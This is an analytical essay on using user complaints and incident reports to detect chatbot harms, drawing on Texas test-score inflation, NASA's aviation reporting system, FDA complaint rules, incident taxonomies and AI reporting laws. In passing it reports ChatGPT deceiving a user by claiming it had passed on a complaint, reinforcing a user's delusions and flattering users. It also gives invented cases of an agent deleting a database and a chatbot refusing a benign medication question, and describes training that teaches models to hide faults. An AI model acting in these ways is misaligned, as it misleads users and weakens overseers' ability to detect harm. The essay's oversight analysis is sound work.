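Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents while two logging systems broke down together. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions. Combined with a record of what the agents had changed by the end, the two logs gave a 95% range that contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. (Technical faults had ruled out another 23 runs.) With the logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 runs, because both logs had lost the same actions.

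Thumbs ratings and a harm form resemble those two logs because both lose whatever users fail to notice, so comparing them would reveal little about what both had missed. Theodoro also found that the method can fail without warning. In one simulation, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the final record couldn't show. The range then contained the true value in only 19% of trials, although it was barely wider than before. A company therefore has to judge whether the assumptions hold from how it collects its data, since it can't tell from the estimate.

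### What an audit found in Texas schools

Schools have much longer experience with measures that people try to raise. In the 1990s, Texas tested its pupils every year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass to graduate, and the scores affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared Texas's state test scores with results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for pupils or teachers. Outsiders choose the schools at random, trained staff, rather than class teachers, usually give the test, and each pupil answers only some of the questions, so schools have little reason or opportunity to prepare for it.

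Between 1994 and 1998, the reading scores of Texas fourth-graders rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on TAAS, depending on the racial group. On NAEP they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, roughly in line with the rest of the country. The gap between white and black pupils grew slightly on NAEP, but on TAAS it shrank to about half the size of the NAEP gap. A company's complaint figures could similarly be misleading about which groups of users its product has become safer for.

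The audit showed that some of the gains were real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores in Texas rose substantially on NAEP, and by more than in the country as a whole, though again by much less than on TAAS. An audit can show how much of an improvement is real, and a company would want to know that before it cut its safety staff or abandoned a training method that was partly working.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils in 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on TAAS tended to do well on the other tests. But a school's average on TAAS was almost unrelated to its averages on the others, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21, while school averages on the other tests correlated strongly with each other. TAAS would therefore have been nearly useless for choosing the best school, and complaint counts could be just as unhelpful to a company choosing between models.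 Klein and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from these 20 schools, which were not a representative sample.

They suspected that schools were drilling pupils in the kinds of questions TAAS used, but they had not studied the cause. They also cited earlier studies by Daniel Koretz and others that found inflated scores elsewhere. The two tests may partly measure different skills, and a difference between them doesn't prove that NAEP is right. Another RAND study published that year praised Texas's NAEP results, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the conflict between the two studies. That dispute was mainly about how impressive the NAEP gains were, so it doesn't explain why the TAAS gains were several times larger.

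Klein and colleagues recommended regular "audit testing" with an outside test, and separate sets of measures for decisions about pupils and decisions about teachers and schools. The NAEP comparison was informative because nobody had anything to gain from a high NAEP score. If a company paid its engineers according to the results of its harm audit, they would gain from good results, and the audit would have the same problem as the TAAS.

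### A separate team, as in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a well-documented example of one organisation collecting reports for another and keeping them from being used against the people who send them. The crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974 led to its creation. The crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

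The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and penalises pilots who break its rules, opened a reporting programme in 1975 and promised most reporters that it would not discipline them. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) says the programme ran for about a year "without result" because pilots' organisations didn't trust the FAA. The agency then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports and remove the names.

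NASA started collecting reports in April 1976. Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter, and the system received 16,000 in less than three years. The total now exceeds 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The waiver of penalties can't explain the increase by itself, since the FAA had offered one before. But pilots' organisations also began to recommend the system after some small changes to its rules, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from NASA's independence.

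NASA's way of handling reports would suit a harm team. An analyst phones the reporter if anything is unclear and only then removes the name. According to Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the reporter receives a dated receipt, a thank-you letter, blank forms for next time and the system's safety newsletter within days. By contrast, Allan Brooks had to write to OpenAI's support desk repeatedly to find out whether anyone had read his report.

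Keeping the reports apart made enforcement harder. The FAA's head complained in 1979 that the waiver had prevented 116 penalties against airline pilots in two years, during which the agency had completed 324. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. A congressman replied that more than a quarter of the lost cases were lost because the FAA missed its own deadlines. The FAA eventually narrowed the waiver but kept the ban on using the reports themselves as evidence, and wrote the ban into its regulations. Reynard, who directed the system, thought it could have worked without the waiver but not without the ban.

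The comparison with AI is imperfect because a pilot may be reporting their own mistake, while the woman with the blood thinner did nothing wrong. In a chatbot company, the people with something to lose are mainly those who built the product. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* warns that organisations running their own reporting systems may be tempted to suppress information that makes them look bad. A harm team inside an AI company would therefore need direct access to conversations, managers outside the product group, and pay that depends on neither growth nor the number of complaints. It would still be less independent than NASA unless it could also share its findings with an outside body.

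Independence can also leave a team without influence. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that NASA's system doesn't demand or monitor repairs because even a hint of bias could discourage people from reporting. In its first quarter, the system sent 130 warnings. The FAA and others replied to 108 of them and were acting on 70.

The reports also don't measure how often things go wrong. NASA gets several thousand reports each year of aircraft leaving their assigned altitude, and it cautions that these could be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Aviation shows how to get people to report the problems they notice, but a company would still need audits to find the ones they miss.

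### Would known harms go unfixed?

Refusing to train on harm reports seems to have a serious drawback, because more people could be hurt. If hundreds of people have told a company that its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, protecting a statistic doesn't justify keeping their messages from the engineers.

But a company can act on a report without training on it. Similarly, the FAA couldn't use NASA's aviation reports to punish pilots, but in 1979 those reports still led an airport to resurface a dangerously slick runway and mapmakers to correct out-of-date charts.

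In the case of the dangerous dose, the company could block such answers the same day or add a warning to the model's instructions. Investigators would then look for the cause, and might find that the model gives the usual limit for each painkiller correctly but doesn't account for what else the patient takes. Pharmacists could write 300 new questions, with correct answers, about other combinations of medicines. Engineers would train the model on 200 and test it on the other 100. The woman's complaint would stay out of the training set, and the company would use later reports and audits to check whether the repair had worked for real users.

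Such a repair damages detection much less than training on complaints does, because only the right dose matches the pharmacists' answers, however convincing a wrong one sounds. Complaints about doses should then fall because fewer doses are wrong, which an audit can confirm.

Writing new training cases, instead of training on user reports, works best when experts can diagnose the fault and mark answers as right or wrong. Flattery is harder, since people disagree about how it differs from kindness, and a company may not know why its model flatters. Writing new cases also takes time. If a severe harm continues and investigators can't find the cause within a few weeks, the company should probably train on the reports, stop using the number of such reports to measure the harm, and rely on audits instead.

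Some reports don't need to be kept out of training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, an essay about imperfect signs of good behaviour in AI, argues that developers should train on some of these signs and hold others back. A report that a program crashes is a good candidate for training, but a user's opinion of a medication dose is a poor one.

### How much pressure leaks through launch decisions?

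A company that keeps reports out of training but uses them to choose which model to launch still puts some optimization pressure on them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay about tests for AI systems with unintended goals, argues that this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training and illustrates the difference with simple numbers.

Suppose only 10 of 100 candidate models are safe, and a test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Nine safe models and nine unsafe ones pass. If the company launches one of these at random, that model has a 50% chance of being safe. Now suppose the company trains a model until it passes, instead of choosing among existing ones. If a model can easily learn to pass without becoming safe, the chance that it is safe may stay at 10%.

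The difference is smaller in practice because, as the essay concedes, engineers learn from earlier scores and usually look for the best score, not just a pass. The advantage also depends on the test. If only 1% of candidates were safe, and safe ones were only twice as likely to pass as unsafe ones, choosing a candidate that passed would raise the chance of getting a safe one from 1% to about 2%.

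For harm reports, the leak depends on why candidates differ. If ten models' harm rates typically vary by 10% around the average, and their sensitivities independently vary by the same amount, the model with the fewest reports will have about 20% fewer than average. Roughly half of that reduction comes from less harm and half from lower sensitivity, so harm is only about 10% lower. If the company chooses the model with the fewest reports at each of five launches, and each new set of candidates starts from the previous choice and varies as much as before, reports fall by about 66% and harm by about 42%.

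If harm varied three times as much as sensitivity, about nine-tenths of the improvement would be real. That share depends on what else the company trains on. Candidates probably differ little in how well they hide their faults if they have never learned from users' ratings, but they may differ a great deal if they have, and then less of the improvement would be real.

A company can reduce the leak by blocking a launch when reports exceed a limit, instead of launching whichever model has the fewest reports. It can also keep two audits, one for launch decisions and another, perhaps twice a year, that plays no part in them. A disagreement between win rates on two kinds of traffic helped Meta notice that one of its models had overfitted, and a disagreement between the two audits could give a similar warning. The second audit can't stay completely separate, because the company has to act if it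 finds a serious harm. After that, the company should draw a new sample, since the old one has helped to shape the model.

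## Can incident taxonomies and reporting rules keep the two uses apart?

A harm team can act only on the messages that reach it, so a company needs a rule for which messages to send it. An incident taxonomy can serve as that rule by sorting messages into classes. The company can then give each class a person who must act, a deadline and a list of permitted uses. An invented example follows.

| Class | Test | Who acts | Deadline for a first look | Can engineers train on it? |
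|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The user is unhappy, but nothing points to harm | Product team | None | Yes |
| Flaw | The model broke a rule it should follow | Engineers | 30 days | Yes, once investigators have ruled out harm |
| Hazard | The fault could plausibly hurt someone | Harm team | 3 days | No |
| Incident | Someone has come to harm | Harm team | 1 day | No |
| Serious incident | Someone has died or come to serious harm | Harm team and senior managers | Same day, then any legal deadline | No |

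Someone has to sort written complaints before they enter the training data, because a company can't easily remove what a model has learned from a message, and a company like Cursor may train on it within hours. When in doubt, the sorter should choose the more serious class. Sending a harmless complaint to the harm team wastes a few minutes, while the opposite mistake may hide an injury.

Published taxonomies supply definitions like those in the table, and laws supply some of the deadlines. But the main published schemes have nothing like the last column, the one that would keep training and harm detection apart.

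### What the published schemes record

The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates incidents, in which an AI system has led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) turned these definitions into a standard form. The form has 29 questions, chosen from 88 in four existing schemes, and seven are mandatory. Whoever fills it in must give a title, a description, supporting material, the type and severity of the harm, the AI system's part in it, and their own connection to the event. The name and version of the AI system are optional, so a report may not show whether the harm came before or after an update.

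The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, defines incidents more broadly, to include any alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. If the harm is only a possibility, the database calls it an issue, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

Editors can use a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, to add detail to an entry. The taxonomy has 70 fields and separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Labelling incidents in this much detail takes a lot of work, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted only 214 incidents with CSET labels.

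*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from flaws instead of harms. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow an AI system to violate a written or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. Its online form accepts flaws, hazards and incidents, and sorts them with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next, and only six fields are compulsory.

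The form can then send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Because an outside body would hold a copy, this could make it harder for a company to dismiss a report of harm as a quality problem, as it might otherwise do. But Longpre and colleagues designed the form mainly with researchers and security specialists. Even many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about existing reporting channels, so the woman with the blood thinner is unlikely to find this one.

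To check its feedback channel, a company would also need to know how each harm came to light. The OECD form records who is reporting, but not whether the harm first surfaced through a complaint, an audit, a lawsuit or a newspaper. FLARE-AI's three sorting questions don't cover this either. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that comes closer, since it records when the incident began and when someone detected it. A growing gap between those dates would be a warning sign, but it would not show which channel had become slower.

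It would help a great deal if incident reports also recorded whether a user had complained about the harm before anyone else noticed it. Suppose a company learns of 100 serious harms in a year, and users had complained about 40 of them first. If the next year's figure is 15 out of 100, complaints have probably become worse at detecting harm, even though the number of known harms is the same. The comparison would be rough, because harms that nobody found would be missing from both years.

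### Five messages

The differences between the schemes become clearer with some invented messages, all sent to AI companies in the same week.

A student complains that the chatbot calls every question he asks brilliant. The woman taking the blood thinner reports the dangerous dose that her pharmacist caught. An accountant writes that a chatbot spent three weeks convincing him he had found a way to abolish poverty, and that he has since quit his job and started seeing a psychiatrist. A shop owner reports that a coding agent deleted her customer database and that she lost two days of orders. A father complains that the chatbot refused to say whether his daughter could take two cough medicines together.

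| Message | OECD | AI Incident Database | FLARE-AI | Serious incident under the EU's AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of tone | Neither incident nor hazard | Not an incident | Flaw, if it breaks a policy on flattery | No |
| Wrong dose, caught in time | Hazard | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard | No |
| Delusion over three weeks | Incident | Incident | Incident | Yes, if the harm to his health was serious |
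| Deleted database | Incident | Incident | Incident | Only if the damage was serious |
| Refusal | Neither, unless it could lead to harm | Not an incident, unless harm nearly followed | Flaw, if it breaks a policy | No |

The schemes differ most in how they classify the dose case. If this were a company's only case that week, it would have had no incidents under the OECD's definitions but one under the database's. Under the OECD's definitions, the case is a hazard rather than an incident because the pharmacist intervened, but the chatbot's answer was just as dangerous as it would have been otherwise. A company should therefore count such hazards and incidents together when judging the model, but keep them apart when deciding how urgently to help someone or notify a regulator. To do both, it needs to record the fault and its outcome separately.

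How the accountant's message is classified depends on when he writes it. Two weeks earlier he might have thanked the chatbot for taking his ideas seriously, and nothing in that message would have flagged it for the harm team. CSET's taxonomy might also split his case, with the lost salary counted as tangible harm and the false belief as intangible.

The student's complaint looks the least important, and the invented rule above would let the company train on it at once. But OpenAI's expert testers had raised concerns about tone before OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update. One student's irritation doesn't show that anyone is in danger, but hundreds of similar messages after an update might. Investigators should therefore also read a random sample of the messages in the lowest class.

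The refusal raises a similar problem. The OECD's form lists failure to act as one way an AI system can be involved in an incident, so the refusal the father complained about could be part of one if his daughter came to harm. A sorter who sees only his message can't know whether she did.

### Allan Brooks enters a public record

The OECD also runs an AI Incidents Monitor, which searches news coverage for incidents and hazards. Its entry on Allan Brooks, *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man*, lists seven articles from 8 to 11 August 2025, more than two months after Brooks began talking to ChatGPT about pi. The entry classifies the harm as psychological and the severity as an AI incident.

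Brooks's case became public because journalists wrote about it. Three of the seven articles, including one in the New York Times, have almost the same headline, so they are not seven independent confirmations. Someone with a similar experience who never spoke to a reporter would be missing from the monitor. The entry also doesn't mention that Brooks had written to OpenAI's support desk, so readers cannot use it to learn whether the company's own channel had picked up the case.

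An AI system wrote the explanations for the classification. All seven classify the event as an incident, but they differ on what went wrong. Several describe a malfunction in ChatGPT, while the one for the India Today article attributes the harm to the system's design and training and states that the system did not malfunction "per se". A researcher counting malfunctions would therefore get a different answer depending on which article's label they used.

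Public records can still help a company check how it classifies complaints. For every case in the news, investigators could search the company's tickets for an earlier message from the same person and see how staff had classified it. This would show where the sorting had failed, and in Brooks's case it would have led investigators to his support ticket. It would not give a fair estimate of sensitivity, because the press prefers dramatic cases.

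### How medical device companies sort complaints

Medical device manufacturers in the United States already sort complaints under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or spoken allegation that a device on the market is deficient in, for example, quality, safety or performance. The user doesn't have to prove the allegation or use a special form.

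The manufacturer must then assess whether the complaint describes an event it has to report. This includes any event in which the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It also includes a malfunction that would be likely to cause a death or serious injury if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. If it decides not to investigate a complaint, it has to record why. (In February 2026 the FDA rebuilt its quality rules around an international standard, ISO 13485, which also requires this.)

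The FDA doesn't regulate most general-purpose chatbots as medical devices, but its rules would work well for the five messages. The malfunction test would catch the wrong dose even though nobody took it, because the next user might not ask a pharmacist. The student's complaint would need only a brief assessment. The rules would also have helped with Brooks's ticket, because anyone who decided not to investigate it would have had to write down why a report of severe psychological harm needed no further attention.

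A company also gains little under these deadlines by leaving messages unread. The 30 days generally start when any employee, including someone on the support desk, learns of a reportable event. It's less clear how such a rule would work when an AI assistant is the first line of support, because no employee has learned of the event if only the assistant has read the message.

This model has limits, because sorting reports well can't make up for the complaints that people never send. The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, yet it warns that they cannot be used on their own to work out how often a device causes harm, partly because many events go unreported.

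The rules also allow manufacturers to use complaints to improve their devices, which is one of the purposes of complaint handling. This is much less of a problem for a device such as an insulin pump than for a chatbot. Training a chatbot on complaints can make it better at persuading users that nothing is wrong, whereas fixing a pump's leaking valve doesn't make leaks harder for patients to notice. An AI company would therefore need to add a restriction that the device rules don't contain.

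### Which rules apply in December 2026?

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents, but they apply to different companies and start from different levels of harm.

| Rule | In force? | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice |
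| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main obligations start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Google Play's policy on AI-generated content | Since 2024 | Offensive content in apps | None for reporting to an authority |

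The EU's rules come closest to covering harm to an ordinary chatbot user. Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to track, document and report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to newly released models from August 2025, and the European Commission begins enforcing them a year later.

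A company can follow the Code of Practice to meet this duty. Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter* gives it two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. A hospital stay after a wrong dose could qualify as serious harm to health, and so could the accountant's delusion, because health explicitly includes mental health. The woman who checked in time would at most appear in the data on near misses, which the company has to include in its final report if the near misses seem connected to a serious incident.

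The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. This could reward a company for not looking, but the Code limits that advantage by requiring signatories to check sources such as police reports, the press, social media and incident databases, and to tell users about any direct reporting channels. The Code's drafters expected the obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

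Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires serious incidents to be reported, covers high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main obligations for these systems, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still gives August 2026 for Article 73. The postponement may not change that date, but the reporting duty can have little effect before the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

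California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. It applies to developers of the largest models, and Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, one after someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and the other after the developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

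None of the five messages would meet this definition. ChatGPT's false claim that it had passed on Brooks's complaint wouldn't either, because ChatGPT deceived a user, not its developer. New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition, so it will not cover these cases either. Both laws are meant to address catastrophes, and users' complaints are unlikely to be the best way to detect those.

Google Play's policy requires developers of Android apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive content without leaving the app. This gives many more people a way to report, but an answer that gives the wrong dose in calm language isn't offensive, and the policy does not require anyone to tell an authority about an injury.

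### Does any rule limit training on users' reports?

None of these rules forbids a company from training on users' reports of harm. Google even tells app developers to use them to inform their filtering and moderation. This is sensible for protecting users, but a filter built from complaints mainly removes the kinds of content that people already complain about.

The EU's Code keeps the two uses apart for independent evaluators, but not for users. Companies must give these evaluators access to their models for testing. The companies may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. The same clause could cover users' harm reports with very few changes to the wording. Complying would be harder, because companies know which conversations come from evaluators but would have to search millions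 of ordinary ones for reports of harm.

The Code also requires companies to describe the limitations of their safety measures to the EU's AI Office. It gives the example that training on bad behaviour may make "identifying future instances of such behaviour more difficult". A company that trains on complaints and then cites a fall in complaints as evidence of safety should therefore explain why the fall reflects less harm. This is only a duty to disclose, so the company may continue the training. It has to publish only a summary of its report, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

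The rules on record-keeping may do more to separate the two uses. Companies that follow the Code must describe the inputs and outputs that led to the harm in a serious incident, and must keep information about the incident for at least five years. Google keeps feedback on Gemini for up to three years. A company whose feedback store deletes conversations earlier than the Code allows, or removes details that investigators need, would have to keep records of serious incidents in a separate file. The training staff could still have a copy of the original message, but investigators would no longer depend on the store used for training.

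Privacy law may also limit training on some reports, such as those that contain health information. These limits protect the person who wrote the report, but they would not stop a company from choosing the model with the fewest complaints, because that only requires counting them.

### High thresholds and gradual harms

Without legal thresholds, a regulator might miss the one important report among two million trivial ones, and companies would spend money on forms that could have paid for investigators. But flattery, dependence and bad personal advice often do a little damage to many people. If one conversation in 10,000 contributed to the end of a friendship, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would contribute to 10,000 such losses daily, and probably none of them would count as a serious incident.

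Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers want companies to report all incidents, however minor, because small harms can be severe in total. Treating a pattern of complaints as a hazard would take less work. For example, a company could send all the complaints about a problem to the harm team once 50 people had described it within a month, even if no single complaint would qualify as a hazard.

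Such a limit should not depend on complaints alone. If training makes a fault harder to notice, complaints may stay below 50 while the fault harms just as many people. A count from independent audits would be more reliable.

Companies also have to decide what to count as one incident. If a chatbot gives ten people the same wrong dose, an engineer may count one fault where the families count ten injuries. The EU's Code allows a company to include similar serious incidents in the report on the first one if they happen within the reporting period. This saves paperwork, but the number of reports then doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Sidhu and colleagues list two open problems in the field: what to count as one incident, and whether all companies should sort incidents in the same way.

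The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently. A researcher studying causes, for example, needs different categories from one studying injuries. But a label that determines who can use a message can create a conflict of interest. If labeling a message an "incident" triggers an investigation and delays a launch, while labeling it a "complaint" adds it to the training data, a product manager has a reason to prefer "complaint". Someone outside the product team should therefore assign the labels, and a second person should label a sample of the same messages without seeing the first person's labels. If the two often disagree about the same kind of message, the definition needs revising.

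### Can an AI system do the sorting?

A company with hundreds of millions of users will almost certainly use AI to sort their messages. Suppose it receives 100,000 written complaints a month, of which 50 describe an injury. An AI sorter finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The harm team has 2,044 messages to read, which would take one person about ten working days at 200 a day. That isn't fast enough for an urgent case, but two or three readers and a priority queue would help.

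The five missed injuries are much harder to find because they are among almost 98,000 messages that nobody has read. A random check of 2,000 of those messages would find a missed injury in only about one month in ten. The company can get a better idea of what its sorter misses by planting test messages, such as rewritten old injury reports, and counting how many are sorted into the right class. This works best for harms the company already knows about, because nobody can write a test message for a kind of injury they haven't thought of.

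The sorter can also make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both run on the same model, and that model treats the dangerous dose as safe, the sorter may treat the woman's message as mistaken and classify it as a disagreement over facts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges did worse on problems they had trouble solving themselves, and the same weakness could easily affect the sorting of complaints.

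The best protection is to have the sorter decide only whether the user alleges that the dose was dangerous, which is easier than deciding whether it was. The FDA and the AI Incident Database both start from allegations, and a pharmacist can check the facts later. This would have been enough to flag Brooks's ticket, which plainly described severe psychological harm. It doesn't help with the accountant's message from two weeks earlier, when he had no complaint.

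A sorter that learns from old tickets may also repeat old errors. If support staff had filed messages like Brooks's under factual mistakes, a model trained on their decisions would do the same, consistently enough to look reliable. A model from a different developer, with labels written by clinicians and other experts, would be less likely to make these errors. The two models would probably still share some errors, since developers train their models on much of the same text.

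People who aren't reviewing complaints also notice problems that automated systems miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services, which found that humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents were mostly operational faults, which should be easier to detect automatically than a damaged friendship.

Updating the sorter can also change the incident count. If a company replaces both its chatbot's model and its sorter in the same week, and the count falls from 50 to 35, the chatbot may be safer or the new sorter may be missing more incidents. The company can tell which by running both sorters, old and new, on a month of messages sent after the change. If the old sorter still finds 50 incidents, the drop came from the new sorter.
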